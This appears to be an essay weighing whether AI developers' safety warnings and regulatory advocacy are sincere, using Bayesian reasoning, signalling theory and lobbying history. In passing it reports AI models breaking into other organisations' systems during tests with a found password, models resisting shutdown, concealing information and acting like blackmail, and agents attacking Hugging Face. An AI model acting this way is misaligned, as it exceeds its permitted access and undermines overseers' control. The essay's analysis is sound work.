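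Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, doubts that people often treat a speaker's motives as proof that the speaker is wrong. In a 2005 talk he describes, a Canadian government scientist told the audience that almost all critics of climate predictions had backers with much to lose. When Hitchcock later asked him about this, the scientist agreed that he was warning people to examine the critics' arguments carefully, not offering proof that they were wrong. LeCun also went beyond motives when he warned Senator Murphy, because he attacked the studies behind the warnings, which people can check.

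Some suspicion is reasonable because we have to take other people's word for most things. Hume's essay on miracles lists having "an interest in what they affirm" among the reasons to doubt witnesses. Hume also thought that the stranger the claim, the better the testimony must be, so a prediction of human extinction would need very good testimony. But this rule can lead people to reject true reports, as Hume's own example shows. An Indian prince who had never seen ice refused to believe the first reports of frost, and Hume thought he "reasoned justly".

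How much to discount a warning depends on how likely the speaker would be to give it if it were false. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a new model can help someone build a biological weapon. A tester with nothing at stake would raise the alarm nine times in ten if the model could do this, and one time in ten if it couldn't. That tester's alarm should raise your estimate to about 69%. Now suppose the alarm comes from a developer that profits from raising alarms, and would do so nine times in ten if the danger were real and eight times in ten if it weren't. The developer's alarm should raise your estimate only to about 22%.

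A self-interested warning shouldn't move you below 20%, though, because while it may be almost worthless as evidence of danger, it isn't evidence of safety. The one exception is when a company has the best access to the evidence and every reason to find proof of danger, yet produces only weak proof year after year. That counts somewhat against the danger.

"Then why are you building it?" is a common reply to the companies' warnings, and it has a similar flaw. Building AI doesn't make a company's warning false, just as a smoker can be right that cigarettes kill. Karpf makes a better charge of inconsistency when he says that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public", because that is a claim about Amodei's priorities, not about AI. Hitchcock thinks it is fair to require an explanation from someone accused of inconsistency. Amodei's explanation is that less careful developers would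 take the lead if careful ones stopped. People can find that too convenient and still believe his warning about the danger.

### When we depend on the company's word

If researchers publish a method and the results of running it on an open-weight model, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the work, so it hardly matters who paid for it. Similarly, the attack on Hugging Face left traces on computers that OpenAI didn't own.

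The companies' most alarming claims are often harder to check. Axios points out that developers use new models weeks before the public sees them, and see early data on future models months ahead, so they often warn about progress no one else can see yet. They may well know something we don't, but we would also have trouble catching them if they exaggerated.

A company's self-interest can make one part of a disclosure less credible than another. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then reached someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. The break-ins are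 embarrassing and could lead to lawsuits, so the company probably didn't invent them. But any company would want to give the reassurance about the models' goals and oversight, and an outsider would need the logs to confirm it.

Estimates of a rule's cost also depend heavily on the company's word. In 1990 Congress created a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, the pollutant the scrubbers were meant to remove. Industry had forecast permit prices as high as $1,500 a ton, but by the mid-1990s permits sold for around $100. Official forecasts were also too high, so self-interest explains only part of the error. A company that wants a rule has the opposite incentive, to understate the cost, and Anthropic has this incentive when it gives assurances about the laws it supports.

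Estimates of extinction risk are even harder to assess. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Outsiders hear it as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. These numbers are personal judgements rather than experimental results, so anything that might bias them is relevant.

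### Is fear a sales pitch?

Trent argues that a story about catastrophe appeals to investors, recruits and legislators because a technology that could kill everyone must be valuable, important to work on, and in need of expert supervision. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Even Altman, who had himself spoken of existential risk in 2023, accused Anthropic of using fear to market its Mythos model, which the company said could get past sophisticated cybersecurity (Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). Altman sells a competing product, so his accusation warrants the same skepticism as Anthropic's warning.

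Only some warnings plausibly double as advertising. A prediction that AI will replace office workers is close to an advertisement for companies that employ them. A warning that a model can break into almost any computer system also suggests that it would be good at finding a customer's security flaws before criminals do. But Anthropic also tells investors that its models have resisted shutdown, concealed information and behaved in ways resembling blackmail, and those disclosures seem unlikely to make customers pay more.

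Critics' best evidence is the timing. Anthropic announced its confidential IPO filing on 1 June 2026, just before its blog post on the possible benefits of slower AI development, and Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that on 19 November the company raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, and that the shares closed 17% higher that day.

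But it is hard to say which dates would have looked innocent, because no day between 1 June and 19 November was far from some step in the share sale. If a company raises money twice a year and a critic suspects any warning within a month before or after, the suspicious periods cover a third of the year. About a third of the company's warnings will then look suspicious even if it issues them at random. The September timing also had another explanation, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic. A fair test would compare how often the company gives warnings near its fundraising with how often it gives them at other times.

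The timing of two essays in the autumn of 2024 is evidence against the critics' claim that AI executives use fear to attract investors, because both essays were optimistic and appeared shortly before their companies announced large investments. Altman published his in September without mentioning extinction, and about a week later OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, his most optimistic essay, in October, and Amazon put another $4 billion into Anthropic in November.

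Some critics would have been suspicious whether AI companies issued warnings before a share sale or stayed silent. The State of AI, a website about the AI business, accuses the industry of dropping talk of the apocalypse to clean up its brand before meeting investors. If warnings and silence before a share sale are both marketing, we can't infer a company's motive from the timing.

Most sellers of AI don't use fear to sell it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AI with general human abilities arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon has called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. If alarm were such good advertising, more companies would probably use it. It may work only for a company that has built its brand on caution, but that is a much narrower theory than Olson's.

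The worry also predates the products and Amodei's boat-racing example from 2016. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control eventually. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". But the age and sincerity of a belief don't explain why a company chooses to advertise it now.

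People outside the companies give similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, has argued for strict laws. Both have spent their careers developing the technology they now fear, so warning about it is uncomfortable for them. Their agreement adds little if they would have given the same warnings even if the danger were imaginary. They share many arguments with researchers at the companies, so they are not fully independent witnesses, but they have less to gain from selling AI.

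Warnings from employees who resign are harder to explain as marketing. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Coxon had joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety. According to The State of AI, he said after resigning that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, then publicly agreed with Coxon and put the risk of extinction within ten years above 10%. This happened ten weeks before a share sale, so it was probably not planned as marketing.

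### What the warnings cost

Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic devoted 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX used 38 of more than 250. The State of AI argues that companies risked little by discussing existential risk when it was only part of the brand, but that they can be liable for what they say in a prospectus. Liability also gives lawyers a reason to list everything, however, because shareholders can't easily sue over a danger they knew about. By Mills's figures, even Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that nobody considers an existential threat, used 50,400 words to describe its risks, compared with Anthropic's 69,800.

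Anthropic gave investors much the same warnings it gives legislators. This is more telling, because a gap between the two would have supported the accusation that the warnings are marketing. Max Tegmark alleges such a gap, saying that Anthropic's leaders warn publicly about AI that improves itself but boast to prospective investors that it is their "competitive advantage". If they do, legislators should hear that too, although an ability can easily be both profitable and dangerous.

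Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) calls extinction "a doozy of a risk factor", but warning investors about it may cost an AI company less than many other warnings. If an investor comes to believe that AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody, Anthropic's shares are worth about a tenth less, but so are Coca-Cola's, and the investor has no reason to sell one and buy the other. A warning about lawsuits or government bans costs an AI company more because the losses would fall mainly on the AI industry.

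Talk of extinction can bring on those lawsuits and bans. Senator Bernie Sanders promised legislation to ban superintelligence after Coxon resigned, citing the industry's admissions. In November he praised California for suing OpenAI for "knowingly" building models without safeguards. A company that has warned about its own product will struggle to claim it didn't know. Such talk also carries a personal risk. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* describes a criminal complaint against a man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and then threatening to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters.

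These drawbacks suggest that fear is poor marketing, but not that the companies knew it would be. Executives who signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI may have expected admiration rather than the backlash they got. Fear has probably helped Anthropic recruit researchers and sell security products, but marketing is a poor explanation for why its leaders believe in the danger.

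### Sincere beliefs that follow interest

A sincere warning can still be biased, because interests affect what people honestly believe. In an experiment published in 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both lost money if they failed to settle. They also earned a bonus for correctly guessing what a judge had awarded. When students learned their roles before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. Plaintiffs and defendants who knew their roles first formed different ideas of what was fair from the same file, despite the bonus for an accurate guess.

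An AI developer's staff have far more at stake when they interpret the evidence. OpenAI has allowed current and former employees to sell shares worth up to $30 million. Most people with that much to gain would find it hard to conclude that their employer should close.

Selection can produce the same result without anybody fooling themselves. Suppose that among a hundred AI researchers, thirty think the danger is imaginary, thirty think it is so great that nobody should build advanced AI, and forty think that careful people should build it. A company like Anthropic will mostly attract the last forty. Its staff will then agree almost completely because of how they were selected, so their agreement is not evidence about AI. When someone like Coxon changes his mind and leaves, the remaining staff agree even more.

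Self-interest casts more doubt on some of the claims Anthropic's leaders make than on others. They have only a mixed incentive to believe that AI is dangerous, because that belief also has drawbacks for them, but a very strong incentive to believe that the world is safer if they are the ones who build it. In their letter to shareholders, they say they founded the company "in large part to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". The claim that AI has dangers has plenty of outside support, but we rely much more on the judgement of people Anthropic has made rich for the claim that its existence reduces those dangers.

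### People who profit from reassurance

Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his shares should also discount reassurances from people with financial stakes of their own. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". In 2016, Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Meta has fought strict rules since. Andreessen and Sacks are investors in technology companies, and strict rules could make many such investments worth less, but these financial interests don't show that any of the four men is wrong.

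Companies have a much longer record of self-interested reassurance than of self-interested warnings. Kayser-Bril (2026) recalls in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero measured the results of such efforts by examining 106 review articles on passive smoking. They found that 94% of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the other reviews. Because industry-linked authors reached that conclusion almost every time, another such review from them would give us almost no information about whether passive smoking is harmful.

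Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies have replaced this method with a radically different one, flooding the public with warnings about possible future risks. That describes Anthropic better than it describes Nvidia or Meta. Kayser-Bril also overlooks how much more we can learn from a warning than from a reassurance. Nearly every seller calls its product safe, whether or not it is, so we learn little when one more does. Sellers seldom call their own product a threat to humanity, so when one does, it is worth at least finding out why.

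Safety organisations aren't neutral either, since donors give more when they are afraid. A professor known for warning about AI would lose standing if the danger faded. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what we should do when all the experts may be biased, and suspects that this is our usual situation. Ranking experts by how impartial they are won't help much. Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* suggests that policymakers consider an expert's interests alongside other things, including whether policymakers can follow the argument and how well the expert's past claims have held up.

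Outsiders will soon be able to test Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents could take over the internet. He gave it a year at most, so by September 2027 they will have some idea of how good his judgement was. If no takeover happens, that won't prove him wrong, because he said only that one "could" happen, and the warning may have led companies to improve their defences. But people will be able to argue about what the agents did that year without having to guess at his motives.

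## How can an outsider test whether safety advocacy is sincere?

Outsiders can't observe a company's motives directly, so they have to infer them from what it says and does. A purely sincere company would support a safety measure it believed in even if the measure lost it money, while a purely strategic one would support safety measures only when they were profitable. Most real companies are probably somewhere in between, but evidence is useful only if companies at the two extremes would behave differently.

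### Statements that cost nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, so sincere and insincere speakers can both make it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows the facts and sends a message to a listener, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The speaker reveals only a rough range in which the truth lies. Cheap talk can therefore still carry information, and it carries more when the speaker and the listener want similar things.

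Suppose an AI company knows how dangerous its next model is on a scale from 0 to 100. Legislators, who think every level equally likely, want to match their response to the danger, but the company wants a response 10 points stronger. If legislators believed precise figures, the company would add 10 to the true one, so they learn to ignore precise figures. The company can still credibly say whether the danger is above or below 30. Legislators then respond at the middle of the range they hear, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". If the true level is 20, the company wants a response of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it has no reason to lie. But if the company wanted a response 25 points stronger than legislators did, even this crude message would not be credible. The same arithmetic applies to a company that wants a weaker response.

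According to *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, a speaker can reveal everything if the listener has identical interests, but the listener may as well ignore the message if the two have directly opposed interests.

Companies' statements about their own motives are nearly useless as evidence of sincerity, because every company wants legislators to think it sincere, whether or not it is. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) argues that explicit ethical commitments cannot on their own signal ethical intent, because a signal works only if the companies that send it reliably behave as it implies. The paper suggests asking how easily a company could send a signal without behaving that way.

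Some public statements have consequences for the speaker if they are false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where lying has no direct consequences, to verifiable claims, which a speaker can withhold but not fake. A blog post about safety is near the cheap-talk end, while a share prospectus is closer to the verifiable end because it carries legal liability.

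### What makes an act convincing

Actions can tell us more than statements, but only if they are worthwhile for a sincere company and not for an insincere one. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out the same condition for employers who can't tell good workers from bad ones before hiring them. In its example, able workers produce 2 and the others produce 1. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit costs an able worker 0.5 and any other worker 1, in money and effort. The employer pays 2 to people with enough education and 1 to everyone else. If "enough" means 1.5 units, an able worker spends 0.75 to earn an extra 1, which is worthwhile. Any other worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same raise, so only able workers get the education and the employer can identify them. This works for any requirement between 1 and 2 units, because everybody would meet a lower one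 and nobody would meet a higher one.

A costly signal therefore works only if it costs a strategic company more than the company gains from it, and costs a sincere company less. A three-month delay loses both kinds of AI company the same sales, but the sincere company also values the added safety. Suppose the delay costs either company $300 million, and a reputation for caution is worth $200 million to either. If the sincere company values the added safety at another $200 million, it gains $400 million by waiting, so it waits. The strategic company would gain only $200 million, so it releases the model.

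Now suppose a share sale is coming and the reputation is worth $400 million. Both companies wait. If the reputation is worth only $50 million, neither does. In both cases, we learn nothing about their motives. So besides showing that a company gave up a lot of money, we have to estimate what a strategic company would have gained by giving it up.

### Weighing several pieces of evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, where 3 to 1 means a probability of 75%:

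odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (share of sincere companies that would do this ÷ share of strategic companies that would do it)

The percentages in this example are invented. It begins with even odds that a company is sincere.

| Evidence | Sincere companies that would do it | Strategic companies that would do it | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the company is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
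| Public statement about safety, on its own | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Costly act, on its own | 50% | 10% | 5 | 83% |
| Withdrawn pledge, after the costly act | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 71% |

The statement hardly matters because nearly every company makes one. The costly act raises the odds of sincerity to 5 to 1, and the withdrawn pledge halves them to 2.5 to 1. A company that never performs the costly act should lose only some trust, because half of sincere companies wouldn't perform it either, compared with 90% of strategic ones. Its absence lowers the probability of sincerity from 50% to 36%.

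People will disagree about the percentages for real companies. Someone who thinks that 25% of strategic companies would perform the costly act should reach only 67%. But disagreeing about a specific percentage is more useful than arguing about whether an executive is a good person. Writing down the percentages before finding out what the company did also helps, because afterwards it is too easy to decide that a cynic would have expected it.

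Some conduct that critics find revealing is only weak evidence of whether a company is sincere. The Next Web reports that Anthropic declined to sign an industry letter on open-weight models in July 2026. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of a Chinese company that makes such models, wrote that the missing names were "far more interesting" than the signatures. But a company protecting its sales would have refused to sign, and so would one sincerely worried about releasing models that can't be withdrawn.

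Multiplying the odds like this also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Ten public statements, counted separately, would raise the probability from 50% to 63%, but if the same communications office wrote all ten, the last nine add almost no evidence. Pledges and costly acts can also overlap. Suppose a company won praise by promising a delay and later dropped the promise. The delay never happened, so we shouldn't count it as a costly act and then subtract something for the withdrawal.

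### Companies with mixed motives

Few companies are wholly sincere or wholly strategic. In *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026) used language models to find 9,917 public positions that 836 large American companies took between 2008 and 2025 on nine divisive issues, which included climate change and abortion but not AI. Only 3% of the positions supported a policy by citing the company's own interests, and taking positions was only weakly related to lobbying and campaign donations. But companies that sell to consumers took more positions than companies that sell to other businesses, a gap of about 40% of the yearly average. Companies also took more liberal positions when more of their own leaders were Democrats. Both customers' tastes and leaders' convictions seem to matter, so a company's positions can change when its board changes, even if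 they were sincere.

When a company's motives are mixed, it helps to ask how much it would give up for safety. If a company loses $300 million by delaying a release to make it safer, and gains a reputation worth $200 million, it must value the added safety at $100 million or more. That is good evidence that it cares about safety, but it doesn't show that the company would give up $10 billion.

### Would the rule cost the company more than its rivals?

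A company's proposal of a rule that would hurt it more than its competitors is evidence of sincerity, because a company seeking an advantage would seldom propose one. The cost to the company alone is a poor guide, since the rule may cost its competitors more. In *The Enemy of My Enemy*, Kennard (2020) found that American companies were significantly more likely to lobby for a 2009 bill to limit carbon emissions if their competitors expected high costs, even though the bill would raise their own energy costs. The aluminium producer Alcoa, for example, supported the bill. It had contracts for hydroelectric power to supply most of its smelting, while its competitor Noranda relied on a utility that burned almost nothing but coal.

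The power company Xcel opposed a renewable energy standard that Colorado's voters approved in 2004, then discovered that the standard was a much heavier burden on its competitors' older gas plants. In 2007 Xcel joined the campaign for a stricter standard.

A strategic company can pass this test by choosing which rivals to exempt. If start-ups barely threaten a large AI developer, it loses little from a rule that exempts them, and that rule may still hurt its closest competitor. Amodei's point is that slowing the very best models would help challengers, but this doesn't establish how a slowdown would affect Anthropic compared with OpenAI and Google.

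Failing this test is only weak evidence of bad faith, because a sincere company can easily fail if it already does the testing it wants the law to require. It is more informative to look for clauses that would make the company do something expensive it doesn't do yet.

### Do its public and private positions agree?

When a company supports a law, it may want the law or may only be settling for it because its position is weak. *Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson 2002) warned that scholars often misjudge what employers want, which is now known as the "problem of preferences". *The "Problem of Preferences"* (Broockman 2012) shows how badly this problem can mislead historians who read only part of the record.

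In 1962 John Byrnes, a leading Republican in Congress, advised his colleagues to call Medicare, the proposed public health insurance for the elderly, "not necessary". After Democrats won the 1964 elections by a landslide, Byrnes proposed a federal insurance plan of his own and even defended it warmly in a closed committee session. But his private papers show that he wanted an alternative to a bigger programme he could no longer stop. When the committee's chairman, Wilbur Mills, unexpectedly added Byrnes's plan to the Democrats' bill, Byrnes "just sat there with his mouth open", according to a witness.

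Broockman recommends comparing what people say at different times and to different audiences, since any single document can mislead, even a private one. Mills, for example, talked about Medicare to elderly voters but avoided the subject with businessmen. This method doesn't settle every dispute. Chapin (2019) praises research by Peter Swenson, who found that many businesses really did support federal health programmes, and that trade associations often opposed them with little enthusiasm from their members.

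For an AI company, the comparison would include essays, letters to committees, draft legislation, statements to investors and the positions of its trade associations. A strategic company can pass by telling everyone the same thing and leaving the opposition to a trade association or an investor. The test can also fail a sincere company that privately asks for less than it wants because it thinks nothing stronger can pass. Cimino defended Anthropic's leaked draft bill partly on these grounds. If the compromise is honest, the company should keep arguing in public for the stronger version over time. Private requests that are sometimes stricter and sometimes milder than the public ones may be the result of confusion, but if they are always milder, self-interest is more likely.

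### Does its support survive when a bill may pass?

A company's support for regulation is strongest as evidence of sincerity when the outcome is in doubt. The company takes a greater risk when a particular bill might become law and the company's endorsement could make the difference. It risks little by supporting regulation in general when no bill is close to passing, or by endorsing a bill that is certain to pass. Broockman notes that drug companies supported the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, in return for concessions, although many of them apparently didn't want it to pass.

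A strategic company can pass this test by supporting a mild bill to prevent a stricter one, or by endorsing a strict bill that it privately expects the governor to veto.

A sincere company may fail this test because the bill is badly written, or because the company is holding back its support to get a better one. In the same health debate, liberal Democrats in Congress threatened to vote against the Affordable Care Act unless it included a public insurance option, although they preferred the bill to nothing. A company that bargains like this is easier to judge if it publishes the changes it wants and promises its support in return. If legislators make the changes, we can see whether it keeps its promise. Anthropic's July 2024 letter on SB 1047 allowed only a partial check, since legislators made only some of the changes.

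### Can anyone else enforce the commitment?

A company's promise is weak evidence of sincerity if the company can drop it without consequence. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways for political leaders to make their intentions believable. They can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment, so that their own citizens will punish them if they back down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method and do better on average by tying their hands. Fearon admits that real leaders don't always behave this way.

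CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in 2023 and added two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs come later, as when a company agrees to continuing inspections. Reducible costs come first but may shrink over time, as when a company invests in models that are easier to interpret. CSET counts a public commitment to test models as tying hands, but it ties a company's hands only if somebody notices and penalises a breach, and most customers probably won't.

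*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper about governments, describes a stronger method called a "foreclosure guarantee", which makes a promise difficult or impossible to break. An AI company might, for example, give an outside body a digital key that the company's largest computers need to begin a training run.

Companies can also weaken a promise through its wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies on whether they had promised to halt development if their safeguards proved inadequate. The best four scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". An outsider could hardly ever prove that xAI had broken that promise.

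A strategic company can pass this test by making an enforceable promise to do what it would have done anyway, or by choosing an enforcer that depends on it for money or access. A sincere company may refuse to bind itself because the evidence could change, or because a less careful rival would overtake it. Concern about rivals doesn't excuse it from supporting a law that binds everyone. Karpf thinks developers would slow down on their own if governments strictly enforced a law making them liable for websites their products hacked. A company that campaigned for such a law would be giving courts a power over it that it couldn't take back. Karpf doesn't expect the industry to demand harsh penalties for itself, so a company doing so would be strong evidence against his view.

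### Does the company accept losses it could avoid?

A company might postpone a profitable model, turn down a large contract or give up a business that it considers dangerous. These acts most resemble Spence's signal, provided that the loss is real and the company had a choice. A strategic company can fake such a sacrifice by announcing that it held back a model for safety reasons when the model wasn't ready or the company had too few chips to run it. The loss may also be real but serve as advertising, like the delay before a share sale.

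A sincere company may refuse to make the sacrifice because it thinks the money will pay for safety research, or that its influence depends on staying among the leaders. Competition also makes the test harder. Rosenstock notes that expensive signals may be incompatible with commercial success. If so, the companies that sacrifice most will tend to fall behind or close, leaving outsiders to compare those that sacrificed less.

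We should also be careful about demanding sacrifices merely as proof. Frankel and Kartik (2026) stress that signalling of this kind reveals information only by wasting resources. Spence's example shows that this waste can leave everyone worse off. If half the workers are able and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. When able workers have to get 1.5 units of education to signal their ability, they are left with 1.25 after its cost, and the others earn 1. Similarly, delaying a harmless model to prove sincerity deprives customers of it and makes nobody safer. It is better to ask for sacrifices that are useful in themselves, such as giving competitors a safety technique that customers would have paid extra for.

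### "We would stop if everyone did"

AI developers often say that they would slow down if their rivals did too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes them as actors who "wish, or claim to wish" to slow down but can't, because others would overtake them. It is hard for an outsider to tell which developers mean it, because until the rivals agree, a sincere company and a strategic one can both make the promise and carry on as before.

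The promise can also be true of a company that cares only about profit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the better of the two AIs gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits. The companies ignore harm to anyone else. When the risk is low, they race. When it is high enough, mutual restraint is stable and racing at full speed is not. In between, either outcome is stable, so two identical pairs of companies could behave in opposite ways depending on what each company expected of its rival.

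*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a different model, in which companies compete for a prize. Racing makes a catastrophe more likely than a coordinated pace would, and in the main example, removing the contest eliminates more than 90% of that added risk. Under either model, we can't infer from a company's racing that it is reckless, or from its wish for everyone to slow down that it is public-spirited.

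Companies could make a promise to pause research easier to test by turning it into a contract. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a plan in which each developer signs a contract with the same outside auditor. A developer would pause certain research if its own model or another developer's failed the auditor's tests for dangerous abilities. Signing would give someone else the power to start the pause. A sincere company might still refuse for fear of breaking antitrust law, but that fear would be no reason to oppose a law that required a pause.

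A company could also sign an agreement that takes effect only when certain rivals have signed. Signing would be convincing if the rivals were likely to sign too, but if one of them never will, the agreement will never bind the company. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, for example, cannot take effect until 44 named countries approve it, and it still hasn't.

One test, which doesn't depend on anyone else agreeing first, is whether a company will let outsiders verify what its unreleased models can do. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress for a while, because a cheat can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A company that really wants a joint slowdown therefore has a reason to allow verification. It may have good security reasons not to show its models to rivals, but it could show them to an evaluator its rivals trust.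 It should also be able to say which companies would have to stop, for how long, and what evidence would convince it that they had. Otherwise, it can always claim that another company is still racing.

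## What have developers given up for safety, and which promises have they withdrawn?

In an exchange on X, Nathan Calvin of Encode listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that made him doubt its commitment to safety. They included deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and the withdrawal of its promise to pause if its safeguards fell short. Amodei replied with a list of acts that he said had made AI safer at great sacrifice to the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the sacrifices were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. The same doubt applies to most sacrifices by AI companies, including Anthropic's rivals.

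### Models that companies held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT and became the most famous AI company in the world. In hindsight, Anthropic's delay may be the most expensive thing any developer has done for safety. But ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, so Anthropic can't have known how much it was giving up, and a sacrifice is evidence of a company's motives only to the extent that the company expected the loss.

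Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not release it to the public, citing safety and accuracy. A chatbot that made false claims would also have embarrassed Google, whose search business relies on giving reliable answers, and a good one might have drawn users away from its search ads. Google rushed to release a competitor within months of ChatGPT's launch, which suggests that its caution depended on having no serious rival.

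OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and adjusting it before release. Meanwhile, its partner Microsoft tried a version on Bing users in India without approval from the safety board the companies had set up to review such releases. In July 2025, Altman postponed an open-weight model for the second time that summer, saying OpenAI needed more safety tests. A Chinese company had released a strong open-weight model the same day, so some observers suspected that OpenAI's wasn't good enough yet. OpenAI released its model three and a half weeks later.

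The best-known recent case is Mythos, a model that Anthropic previewed in April 2026 to a limited group of companies and organisations so they could fix security flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else. However, it may not have had enough chips to serve everyone, and restricting access made it harder for competitors to copy the model by training on its answers. The announcement also brought the company a lot of publicity. Security could still have been the real reason, because releasing a tool for breaking into computers before anyone had patched them would have been reckless.

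By the autumn, the companies were holding back more. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that Anthropic had pushed back its schedule for new ones. Such a delay is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. Even a company that cared only about profit might delay a model that might attack strangers' computers, because releasing it could ruin the company.

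### Six weeks and fourteen days

At the end of November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, so the delay came well before there was a dangerous model to release. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and related work.

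*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The cost is hard to estimate, but if the next model would add $20 billion a year to sales, a six-week delay would cost about $2.3 billion in sales. Anthropic could recover some of that by using the idle chips to serve customers or improve existing models.

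When StanislavKrym (2026) posted *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked whether the pause was safety washing, meaning safety talk that improves a company's image without changing its conduct. Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that someone inside would expose it. A third claimed that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. If so, Anthropic lost less ground than Amodei's remark implies.

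Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, so the announcement can't have helped sell them. Even the cynical explanation, that the company waited because a delay is bad news for investors, implies that the delay was costly.

Anthropic also began an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long. Anthropic gives up little by waiting two weeks unless AI is already speeding up its research a great deal, and it decides which models count. The trial still deserves modest credit as a small first step and a sensible way to find out whether such a rule is workable.

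### Business that Anthropic turned down

In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to lift restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic's defence contract was worth up to $200 million. The designation also threatened its sales to military contractors, and its executives told a court that it could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the president's order.

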